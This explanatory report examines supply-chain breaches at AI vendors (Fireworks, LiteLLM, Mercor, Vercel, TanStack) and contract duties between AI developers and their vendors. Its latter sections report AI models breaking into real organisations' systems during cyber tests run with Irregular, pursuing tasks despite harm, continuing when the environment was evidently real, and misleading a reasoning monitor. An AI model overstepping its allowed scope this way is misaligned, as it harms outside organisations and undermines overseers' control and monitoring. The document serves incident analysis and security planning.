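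A network limit would probably not have stopped the theft. Uber blamed the lack of alerts partly on "data flows enabled by the compromise on the service provider's system", which suggests the requests came through a connection Uber expected. Short-lived keys would also have failed if the intruder controlled the machine that renewed them. An alert on the amount of data read might have worked, but only if the vendor didn't normally read files in bulk.

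Fireworks discovered the misuse on 6 October but did not tell Uber until 9 October. The intruder reached Uber's data on 7 October. If Uber had cancelled the vendor's credentials on 6 October, the theft would have failed.

**Cursor**, a coding-tool company that SpaceX owns, is closer to an AI developer's position because it used Fireworks to train models as well as run them. It had given Fireworks a read-only key to a storage folder. The folder held records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, by users who had not turned on Cursor's privacy mode. Some of the records contained working credentials, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*.

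The attacker used those credentials to get into several of Cursor's internal tools, which contained old source code, customer-support data and further credentials that users had sent to the support team. On 29 October the attacker used a stolen internal credential to place a tampered copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in Cursor's extension marketplace. Up to 5,000 users may have received it. The attacker tried to use it to gain remote access to their computers, but Cursor said a key step would have failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights (CNA, *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*). The malicious copy used the Claude Code name, but the attacker did not compromise Anthropic's own extension.

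The key to the folder gave narrow access by the usual standards, and its read-only limit presumably worked. These restrictions didn't help much, because the files contained more keys. To judge how much access a credential gives, a developer has to check what the folder contains as well as what the vendor can do there. Cursor could have removed the credentials from the records before sharing them, or deleted the old records.

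Short-lived keys might have stopped the attack at the next step. Most of the records were from 2025, so at least some of the credentials in them had probably been working for ten months or more. According to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, Cursor's monitoring detected the activity and Cursor cancelled the Fireworks key, but the attackers already had a credential that could publish extensions. If that credential had worked only from Cursor's own publishing machines, the attackers might not have been able to use it.

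Attackers stole data from Fireworks, a vendor to **Notion**, which makes software for notes and documents. They took transcripts of users' chats with Notion's AI assistant, affecting fewer than 1% of workspaces, according to Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026). Limiting Fireworks' access to Notion's systems would not have protected the copies it already held, but deleting them would have. Notion said Fireworks had agreed by contract not to retain its data, but didn't explain why the transcripts were there. Fireworks said that it doesn't keep data by default when it runs models for customers, but that Notion also used it to sort chats into categories for a usage report, and the transcripts came from that feature.

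The theft of Notion's data could lead to further unauthorized access, because some users may have pasted passwords or keys into their chats. Notion advised users to replace any they had entered. On 11 November it cancelled keys to its own service that it had found in affected users' messages.

Fireworks replaced credentials, improved its logging and removed unnecessary privileges, according to Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers' personal information*. The last measure suggests that some of its internal accounts had more access than they needed. Customers can limit the keys they issue to a vendor, but they can't fix the vendor's internal permissions.

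### A vendor nobody had reviewed: Vercel and Context.ai

An employee can create delegated access without telling anyone. Many online tools ask users to connect a Google or Microsoft account through a system called OAuth. One click on "allow" gives the tool a token that lets it read email or files. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) explains that the token works without the user's password and keeps working after a password change.

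An employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, had connected a work Google account to a consumer product from Context.ai, which makes AI tools. People could sign up for the product themselves, so Vercel had probably never reviewed Context.ai as a vendor or agreed on security terms with it.

Around February 2026, malware infected a Context.ai employee's computer, reportedly after the employee downloaded cheats for the game Roblox. The attacker used logins stolen from that computer to enter Context.ai's cloud account and take customers' tokens. With one of these tokens, the attacker got into a Vercel employee's Google account, and from there reached Vercel's internal systems and read some customers' environment variables. Vercel disclosed the intrusion on 19 April and declared the incident closed on 16 October (Vercel, 2026).

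Managed devices at Context.ai might well have blocked the malware, but Vercel couldn't require them without a contract. Vercel could have blocked its staff from connecting unapproved tools, or allowed only connections with narrow permissions. Trend Micro recommends treating every connected application as a vendor, reviewing it before approval and checking it regularly afterwards. That would be a lot of work for a company whose staff try new tools every week, but it could start with tools that request permission to read email or files.

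The attacker could read only variables that customers had not marked as "sensitive", but Vercel left new variables unmarked by default, which made the damage worse. One customer said that OpenAI had warned him on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's disclosure, about a leaked OpenAI key that he had stored only at Vercel. This is a single report, and even if accurate, it doesn't prove that Vercel already knew of the intrusion.

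## The vendor's own suppliers: LiteLLM, Mercor and shared dependencies

Someone at Vercel chose to connect Context.ai's product, but a failure can also reach a developer through indirect dependence, when one of its vendors or its own programs relies on a firm or piece of code that nobody at the developer chose. Developers rarely have a full list of what their vendors rely on, and the vendors may not have one either.

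In March 2026 attackers tampered with LiteLLM, free software that lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface. This led to a breach at Mercor, the data-labelling firm, whose customers include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Those developers could put security requirements in their contracts with Mercor, but the contracts couldn't bind LiteLLM's makers, who weren't a party to them. A flow-down clause, which requires a vendor to pass its customer's requirements on to its own suppliers, achieves little when the vendor has downloaded code under an open-source licence.

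### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

LiteLLM has an automated build system that tests new code, scans it for security flaws and packages it for release. The scanner was Trivy, another free tool, and a hacking group known as TeamPCP had already put malicious code into it. As far as LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief can tell, the tampered Trivy copied the credentials for publishing LiteLLM during a scan. Their *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) blames three weaknesses in the build system. It downloaded Trivy without locking it to a specific version, kept the publishing credentials as permanent settings, and ran all its steps in one shared environment, so a scanner that only needed to read code could read the credentials too.

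On 24 March the attackers used them to upload two releases, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the usual public registry for Python packages. The uploads bypassed LiteLLM's release process and its public source code stayed clean, so a user who read that code before upgrading would have found nothing wrong.

According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, the malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so installing the package was enough. Both versions searched the machine for cloud keys, passwords and other credentials and sent them to the attackers.

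An engineer at FutureSearch found the malware because it had a bug. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) describes how the engineer's code editor started an add-on that needed LiteLLM and downloaded the newest version, six minutes after the attackers had uploaded it. The malicious file started Python, which ran the file again, repeating until about 11,000 processes froze the laptop. The infected copy arrived only through the add-on, since the engineer's own project used an older, safe version of LiteLLM.

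Many other programs could have installed the tampered version of LiteLLM in the same way. FutureSearch counted 2,337 PyPI packages that list LiteLLM as a dependency, and 88% of them would have accepted a tampered version. The reach was wider than this because the count leaves out packages that depend on LiteLLM only through another package.

### How long the releases were available

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the first upload at 10:39 UTC and reports that PyPI blocked the releases after about 40 minutes. FutureSearch at first reported 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, which would mean the releases were available until about 13:11.

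PyPI's figure is almost certainly right, because PyPI did the blocking and FutureSearch's log supports the figure. The engineer downloaded the malicious file from PyPI again at 11:58, 79 minutes after the first upload, and reported it straight away. PyPI received its first report 79 minutes after the upload too.

Some accounts also get the day wrong. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) dates the releases to 27 March. According to TechInformed, the attackers moved on to another package, Telnyx, that day, which may explain the confusion.

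PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the tampered versions. The number of victims is probably much lower, because automated systems often download the same package many times a day. The count better indicates how many users take the newest version. At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 downloads a minute, there would have been about 260,000 downloads while the tampered versions were available, so nearly half fetched one of them.

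In August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud service, Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The presence of a company's domain in the archive suggests that the thieves had data from that company, but not that they used it to break into its systems.

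### What Mercor confirmed and what Lapsus$ claimed

About a week after the attack, Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM compromise. It was the first organisation to publicly admit being a victim of TeamPCP's campaign, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks attacks. Around the same time, Lapsus$, an older extortion gang, claimed to have Mercor's data.

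| Subject | What Mercor has confirmed | What Lapsus$ claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Tampered LiteLLM releases | No known explanation |
| Amount of data | No figure | About 4 terabytes |
| Source code | Nothing specific | 939 gigabytes |
| Contractors | Sensitive information about "a very limited subset" of nearly five million | A 211-gigabyte user database, and about 3 terabytes of interview videos and identity documents |
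| Customers | "Very limited" impact on their information | Samples that appeared to include Slack messages and internal tickets |

The Next Web reported the 4 terabytes as fact, but the figure comes from the gang and from court filings, which may just repeat the gang's claim. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that the gang claimed only "hundreds of gigabytes". Lapsus$ was auctioning the data and had a reason to exaggerate. Mercor sells its services to the companies whose secrets it may have lost, so it has a reason to play the breach down. The samples make it fairly likely that the gang had some real data, but they can't show how much.

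It is also unclear how the LiteLLM compromise led to that data. The simplest explanation is that the malware copied credentials from a Mercor machine and someone used them to enter other systems. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that researchers at Wiz think TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$. If so, TeamPCP could have passed the credentials to Lapsus$. Mercor has confirmed neither point.

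Mercor (2026) published its findings on 25 June, after an investigation with outside experts. Its account of the contractors is vague enough to be consistent with much of what its critics allege. According to one lawsuit, more than 40,000 people were exposed, which would be under 1% of nearly five million and could still count as "a very limited subset".

Meta paused its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but kept working with it. Mercor says the effect on customers was small because many of them have the labelling done on their own platforms, so their material was never on Mercor's systems. That is plausible, and a developer can check whether it is true of its own projects. But even a small leak can do harm, and the leak from Mercor reportedly helped outsiders find Mythos.

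### Why training data and labelling instructions are trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Security requirements on a vendor can also help a developer show that it took those steps. A developer that sent its grading methods to a labelling firm without any conditions might struggle to argue later that it had protected them. Publication generally ends trade secret protection, and unlike a patent, a trade secret gives no protection against a rival who discovers the same thing independently.

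Suppose a developer wants its model to answer medical questions better. It pays doctors to write hard questions and grade the model's answers. The instructions they follow might specify how much to penalise a missed drug interaction compared with a needlessly alarming tone. The questions and grades are valuable because doctors' time is expensive. The instructions may be only a few pages long, but they can be worth more to a rival, which could apply them to its own new data.

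The Next Web makes a similar distinction, arguing that competitors can rebuild a dataset more easily than they can copy a training method. That argument may overstate how secret the instructions were before the breach, since every contractor who grades answers has to read at least some of them. A rival would still learn far more from a full set covering several projects than from one contractor.

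According to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*, Mercor's customers worry most that other developers will learn how they train their models. That knowledge could save a rival months of experiments. A model trained on stolen test questions would score well on the test without having become any better. Stolen instructions on which requests a model should refuse could help someone look for harmful requests that it would answer.

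The owner might never learn of this, because a rival that changed its grading would leave no trace outside its own offices. There is no public evidence that any developer has used material from Mercor, but there probably wouldn't be much even if one had.

### Several developers, one vendor

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other but all used Mercor, an example of vendor concentration. The Next Web lists Google as a client too, and argues that this concentration is a structural risk because a single breach can expose several competitors' secrets. A shared vendor is also a more attractive target, since an attacker who gets in once can threaten to publish several companies' data.

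The usual reply is that a large vendor can afford better security. Round-the-clock monitoring costs about the same whether it protects two customers' data or twenty. Five small labelling firms might have nobody watching their systems at night.

Suppose five developers each use a different small vendor, and each vendor has a 4% chance of a serious breach in a year. On average, 0.2 developers a year suffer a breach. If the breaches are independent, the chance that all five developers suffer one in the same year is about one in ten million. If all five instead share one large vendor with a 2% chance of a breach, the average falls to 0.1 and each developer is safer, but the chance that all five lose data together rises to 2%. If the shared vendor attracts so many attackers that its risk rises above 4%, each developer is also worse off than with a separate small vendor.

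Breaches at different vendors are probably not independent, because small vendors often use the same software. The Next Web quotes one estimate that 36% of cloud environments contain LiteLLM. Five labelling firms that downloaded it on the morning of 24 March would all have been exposed at once, so spreading work across vendors gives less protection than it would if breaches were independent.

The Mercor breach shows that money doesn't guarantee good security at a large vendor, though one breach can't show that small vendors are safer. Mercor was worth $10 billion and had raised $350 million a few months earlier, so it could have afforded strong protection. After the breach it audited the outside software it used, began replacing all its credentials regularly and introduced round-the-clock monitoring, which suggests that it had done less of this before. Its annualised revenue had grown from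 $100 million to $500 million in six months during 2025, and security often lags behind such rapid growth.

A developer can get some of the benefit of a large vendor without handing over its files if the vendor's contractors work on the developer's own platform. A breach at the vendor might then expose the contractors' login details, which the developer can cancel. But the developer also has to manage all those accounts, and the Mythos case shows how that can go wrong.

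### TanStack: tampered code without a vendor in between

In May 2026 tampered code reached OpenAI directly. Within six minutes, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of free tools for building websites, according to InfoQ (2026). Outside researchers noticed within about 20 minutes. The malware looked for credentials on any machine that installed it, then tried to copy itself into other packages the machine's owner maintained.

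OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware infected two employees' computers. Those employees had access to some of OpenAI's internal code repositories, and the malware copied a limited number of credentials from them. The repositories also held the certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps, which let a computer tell a genuine app from a fake. OpenAI replaced the certificates as a precaution and gave Mac users until 12 June to update their apps. It found no evidence that anyone had reached user data, used the stolen credentials or signed a fake app.

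OpenAI had no vendor to hold to a contract, so it had to rely on its own controls. After an earlier compromise of Axios, another widely used code library, it had already begun setting employees' computers to block newly published packages. The two infected computers didn't yet have the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download.

AI developers can also pass on tampered code. The same campaign tampered with a package that the French developer Mistral publishes to let programs use its models, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on that attack. LiteLLM was not affected this time because it connects to Mistral's models without the package.

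### LiteLLM's second compromise

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. It moved to short-lived publishing credentials, signed its software images and allowed releases only through an account tied to one laptop in its office, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. Attackers still published a malicious release on 21 October 2026.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the release to May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. LiteLLM soon noticed and removed the file but never cancelled the key. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, the service that stores its code. The token gave the attacker control of all LiteLLM's code and a way to steal two engineers' tokens.

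The attacker then changed the release system to take code from a lookalike project, whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. The approval should have come from the office laptop, but LiteLLM had relaxed that rule a few days earlier to ship fixes faster. Wang points out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

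The release was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the credentials could access.

### Which remedies work against a tampered release

Contracts often set patch deadlines, which give a vendor a fixed number of days to install fixes for known flaws. These deadlines don't protect against a tampered release that is available for two hours, because the danger is in the new version. On 24 March the users who updated fastest were the most exposed. A very short deadline could therefore do harm if it led vendors to install every new version automatically. Anyone who has installed a tampered release needs to find the affected machines and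 replace every credential on them, within hours if the October attacker is typical.

Fixing package versions would have helped a good deal. A company keeps a lock file that records the exact version of each package its program uses, along with a checksum, a short code calculated from the package's contents. Its machines install only those versions and reject any package whose contents have changed. LiteLLM's official software image used fixed versions in March, and the customers who ran it were unaffected. If LiteLLM had fixed its version of Trivy in the same way, the attack might have failed at the first step.

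PyPI warns that a list of version numbers without checksums is not a secure lock file. Lock files also protect only the builds that use them, and a company that publishes a package can't impose its lock file on the people who install it. That is how the add-on brought LiteLLM onto the FutureSearch engineer's laptop. Every company also has to update its lock file sometime, and one that did so at noon on 24 March could have locked in the malware.

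**Delayed updates** deal with that last problem. A company sets its machines to ignore any package published in, for example, the past three days. PyPI or LiteLLM withdrew each of the tampered LiteLLM releases within three hours, so even a one-day delay would have blocked them. The delay also holds back genuine security fixes, so two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip it for security updates by default. An attacker who passed off a malicious release as a security fix might exploit that exception.

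Delays might also work less well if everyone used them, because fewer people would install a bad release on its first day and notice something wrong. PyPI works with researchers who regularly scan packages for malware, so they would probably still catch most crude attacks, but malware that did nothing for its first week would be harder to detect.

**Short-lived credentials** have a more mixed record. When a package's maintainers publish through one of PyPI's "trusted publishers", their build system receives a credential that soon expires, so they don't have to store a permanent one. FutureSearch argues that this would have prevented the March attack, and it would at least have left no permanent PyPI credential for the tampered Trivy to steal. But short-lived credentials didn't stop the other two attacks. At TanStack, attackers got their own code into the release process and took the temporary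 token from the machine's memory as the process ran, according to Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026). In October the attacker took over LiteLLM's release system. In both cases the malware went out under a trusted identity, because a short-lived credential only identifies the system that published a package, regardless of who controls it.

Short-lived keys are more clearly useful to the companies that install packages. A cloud key that lasted only an hour might well have expired before the October attacker tried it. Mercor, or any other vendor, could adopt such keys without waiting for LiteLLM to improve. But the October release also installed tools that let the attacker run further programs on the machine, and the attacker could have taken each new key as it arrived until somebody removed those tools.

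## Test environments run by vendors: who must check what

The incidents so far began when an outsider attacked a vendor or the software it used. A vendor that tests models for dangerous abilities brings a different risk, because the model itself can attack outsiders. In 2026, models from four developers broke into real organisations' systems during tests run with the vendor Irregular. The test environments were connected to the internet, although they were not supposed to be.

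This looks like divided responsibility, in which each party believes the other has put a protection in place. Suppose a developer and a vendor would each catch 90% of setup mistakes by checking independently. About 1% of mistakes would get past them if both checked, but all would if each skipped the check because it trusted the other.

### How Claude reached real organisations

Irregular's tests include capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. To measure what the model can do, developers often run such tests before release and without the safeguards that would stop a customer from using it to hack. The test environment, or sandbox, then has to be isolated well enough to protect people outside the test.

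On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of those runs, all involving Irregular's environments, Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations.

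Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. In four runs, Claude broke into a real company that had the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run it released harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, and in the last it broke into an unrelated company's application.

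The dates below come from Anthropic's posts and, for the other developers, mainly from EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Earliest known incident, which Anthropic found only after its July review |
| April | Earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July |
| May | Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems |
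| Early July | Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 breaks into an outside organisation |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its review and stops all its hacking tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI about an incident with one of its models |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |

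Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until this review. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

Anthropic stopped its own tests on 23 July but didn't notify Irregular until four days later. In the meantime, Irregular could have kept testing other developers' models in environments with the same fault, although nobody has reported an incident from those days. A developer that finds a fault in a shared vendor's system should probably warn the vendor the same day, even if it doesn't yet know what its own model did.

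Anthropic says either company could have tested every route to the internet before the runs began, watched the logs live, or read the network logs and transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did during a run) more carefully afterwards. The first check takes little effort. A small program inside the sandbox tries to reach an outside address, and if it gets an answer, the tests don't start.

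### A fourth incident and a revised explanation

In September Anthropic added the January incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. The July search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

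Anthropic evidently had no reliable list of which tests had run with an internet connection. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that a tester should keep a dated record of each run, including the version of the environment and the network access it allowed. A developer could then find the affected runs with a simple search. The record would have to show the access the machines actually had, since people were wrong about the setting.

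Anthropic also revised its July explanation, which had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well the models act as intended). It decided it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and pursued the task even when this could do harm. It still believes isolated environments would have prevented the incidents.

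This revision weakens the case for one of the easier fixes, telling the model what is off limits. When Anthropic replayed parts of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often if there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. But Claude Mythos 5, the model that had released the harmful software, behaved about the same when Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

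METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. The agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of METR's own tests found no evidence of models hacking outsiders.

No METR findings on the Irregular incidents appear to be public. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal risk report. METR's November report on AI research at Anthropic is separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* For now, outsiders have the companies' own accounts and one transcript that Anthropic released.

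### What Irregular and its other customers reported

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, traces the problem to a single test scenario about a dishonest employee who tries to reach a company's data. Irregular's engineers chose a name for the fictional company without noticing that it matched a real domain, and internet access was open by mistake. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours for a set of tests that includes thousands of simulations. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

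The single scenario doesn't fit well with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three incidents reported in July involved a different scenario. The matching name explains only one of the incidents, while all three involved the open connection. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that incidents with a shared cause are still separate, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*. He also complained that outsiders couldn't check anything in the post.

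Irregular argues that monitoring these tests is difficult because the models are supposed to attack things, so ordinary security software raises alarms constantly. This makes it hard to tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one. The problem matters much less in a sandbox without internet access, where any traffic to an outside address is a sign that something is wrong.

Neither company has explained exactly what they misunderstood. If Irregular thought Anthropic wanted internet access, a written description of the setup would probably have exposed the disagreement. If both wanted isolation and somebody forgot to switch it on, the description would have matched what both wanted, and only a test of the connection would have revealed the mistake. According to EconoTimes, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the tests had run without configured isolation controls and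 mentioned time pressure, which suggests a forgotten setting.

It's also unclear who was supposed to check the network logs. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, asked Anthropic whether anyone was responsible for reviewing them, and complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not answered (Casar, 2026). Each company was therefore probably relying on the other, though this is unproven.

According to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), Meta disclosed on 5 August that Muse Spark 1.1 had similarly broken into an outside organisation during a test. The model obtained information and changed a website's database. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, whose spokesperson called the test the "exact same evaluation", apparently meaning the one behind the earlier disclosures (Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026)).

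Google detected its May incidents in July, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*, but confirmed them only in September. It said Gemini had stopped by itself in all three cases. Four developers had models reach the internet in Irregular's tests, and none has reported noticing before July. This suggests that developers commonly trusted a tester's isolation without checking it.

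### Changes to vendor arrangements

In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company admits that its earlier security work had missed tests, especially those run by third parties. It had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models. It has since resumed them, and has asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to these practices:

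- Run the tests in a hardened sandbox, by default without internet access, and verify the setup before each evaluation begins. Keep the keys to the model outside the sandbox.
- Before the real runs, have the model try to escape from the sandbox, offline and under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target may look for another one elsewhere.
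- State in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed. Phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

By 9 September, Anthropic was describing these as requirements that partners "must meet" before they run unreleased models without safeguards against hacking. It hasn't published the contract terms, so it's unclear whether a partner that skips a check would be in breach.

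Irregular disabled the affected test, expanded its manual review of what models do and set up a team to challenge the company's assumptions about containment. It also plans to agree with customers in writing on each test's setup and to recheck fictional names before each run. It has promised a white paper on testing practices, which had no publication date as of early November. Google said Irregular had changed its testing processes, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, but didn't describe the changes.

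In October Anthropic also sorted its outside evaluators into three tiers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The tiers govern what evaluators may see and publish, and have little to do with how a tester isolates a model.

### Why the developer stays responsible

The hazard in a vendor's test environment comes from the model that the developer supplies. The open connection in Irregular's sandbox was dangerous because developers had provided capable models without their usual safeguards. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did.

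The developer knows the hazard best, or should, because it trained the model and has records of how earlier versions behaved. Anthropic had already described milder forms of the same misbehaviour in published reports on its models. The developer can also close the tester's account or refuse to start a test. In July, Anthropic stopped its tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts.

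However, only the vendor controls the machines. Irregular chose the fictional name and built the simulated network, and Anthropic couldn't have reconfigured Irregular's systems itself. If the developer is responsible for everything, the vendor has less reason to be careful. The vendor is also supposed to be independent, which is harder if the developer whose model it is evaluating can inspect and halt its work.

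The vendor should close the connection because it controls the machines, but the developer should still check that the connection is closed. A simple test from inside the sandbox is enough, and running it gives the developer no say in how the vendor scores the model. The argument that the developer knows its model best is weaker than it looks, since Anthropic admits that its own checks hadn't warned it of misbehaviour this severe. But a developer that can't predict what its model will do has even more reason to insist on isolation.

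Anthropic accepted much of this when it wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That commitment covers repairs but does not settle who would pay for the damage.

### A sample division of duties

If a contract makes both parties responsible for everything, each may leave the work to the other. It is safer to give each party its own named tasks and have the developer check the isolation that the vendor sets up.

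| Subject | Vendor's duty | Developer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Close every outside connection except the one to the model, and record the settings for each run | Test the isolation from inside the sandbox, and withhold the model if the test fails |
| Monitoring | Watch network traffic live and end any run that contacts an unapproved address | Watch the model's reasoning and actions live, and warn the vendor at once of anything out of bounds |
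| Power to stop | Shut down the machines without waiting for the developer's consent | Cut off the model without waiting for the vendor's consent, and approve any restart |
| Notice to people harmed | Give the developer the network logs, and warn every customer whose tests used the faulty setup | Identify the affected organisations and contact them by a fixed deadline |

**Network isolation** needs retesting whenever the setup changes, because one wrong setting can reopen the connection. Passing the test shows that no ordinary route is open, but a capable model may still find an unknown flaw, as OpenAI's did. Some tests need internet access to be realistic. In one such test at the UK's AI Security Institute, agents exceeded the limits of their task and acted against real people, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). For these tests,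 the vendor can allow access to a short list of addresses, which the developer should approve. An overly permissive list contributed to an incident with a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration, and Evidence* (2026).

Both parties are responsible for **monitoring**, because a check on the model's reasoning can miss behaviour that an alarm on outside traffic, which doesn't depend on what the model writes, would catch. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. But a separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's repeated statements that the environment was simulated.

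Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), recommends testing **emergency shutdowns** and warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Voluntary practices that three US agencies published in October ask operators to confirm that monitoring, network limits and shutdown controls work before a restart, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

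**Notifying people harmed** should be one party's job, or the developer and the vendor may each assume that the other has done it. The victims usually have no contract with either company and may not know that anything happened. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the party that caused the harm also held the main evidence of it. The developer is better placed to notify victims if it has the transcripts, but it may need the vendor's network logs to work out whom the model reached.

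The vendor is better placed to warn its other customers. SC Media argues that a tester should have to report a serious defect to every customer whose runs used the faulty environment, even if the defect was found in someone else's test. In July, such a warning took two days to get from Anthropic through Irregular to OpenAI. Even a strict reporting deadline would have done little about the January incident, because Anthropic took more than six months to find it.

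## What makes a security requirement enforceable

Dividing duties between a developer and a vendor only helps if the developer can hold the vendor to its share. A developer can enforce a security requirement that meets four conditions:

- A contract binds the vendor to it.
- It is specific enough for the vendor to fail it.
- The developer can check whether the vendor has met it.
- Failure has a consequence that the vendor wants to avoid.

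Suppose a labelling firm's staff keep a developer's grading instructions on their laptops. If the contract only requires the firm to keep its devices secure, the two companies could argue for months after a theft about whether a login password was enough. Requiring the firm to encrypt the full disk of every laptop that holds the instructions leaves much less to argue about. The developer also needs a way to find unencrypted laptops before one is stolen, such as a monthly report from the firm's device-management software. If the report lists any, the developer needs a remedy, such as withholding new instructions until the firm has encrypted those laptops.

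If a vendor breaks a security requirement in its contract, the developer can usually sue for damages, even if the contract names no consequence. But the developer would have to prove its loss, which is difficult if no theft has happened yet or if a rival has secretly learned from a stolen document.

Guidance on vendor contracts can cover the right subjects without being specific enough to enforce. For example, P-SSCRM calls for contracts that require vendors to monitor for leaks and give "timely notification" of security threats, but it leaves the buyer to decide how many hours "timely" means.

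### What falls short of a requirement

A supplier code of conduct describes, usually in general terms, how a company expects its vendors to behave. A contract can make the code binding, but it is hard to show that a vendor has breached a duty as vague as acting responsibly. OpenAI requires its vendors to send its supplier code to their staff and collect a formal acknowledgement, which proves only that the staff received it.

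A vendor's answer to a security questionnaire describes its practices on the day someone fills in the form. A vendor that truthfully reports in March that its staff log in with a second factor can drop it in April without breaking a promise, unless the contract obliges the vendor to keep the answer true.

Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026) requires every supplier in the programme to confirm each year that it complies with Microsoft's data protection requirements. Suppliers assess their own compliance, but if one doesn't respond within 90 days, its status turns red and Microsoft can't process new orders for the work the programme covers.

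A certificate records what an auditor concluded about a vendor's controls. It doesn't oblige the vendor to renew it, so the developer's contract has to. A public promise is even further from a requirement. OpenAI's November 2025 announcement that it was raising its security requirements for all vendors did not itself place a duty on any vendor.

### OpenAI's terms for its vendors

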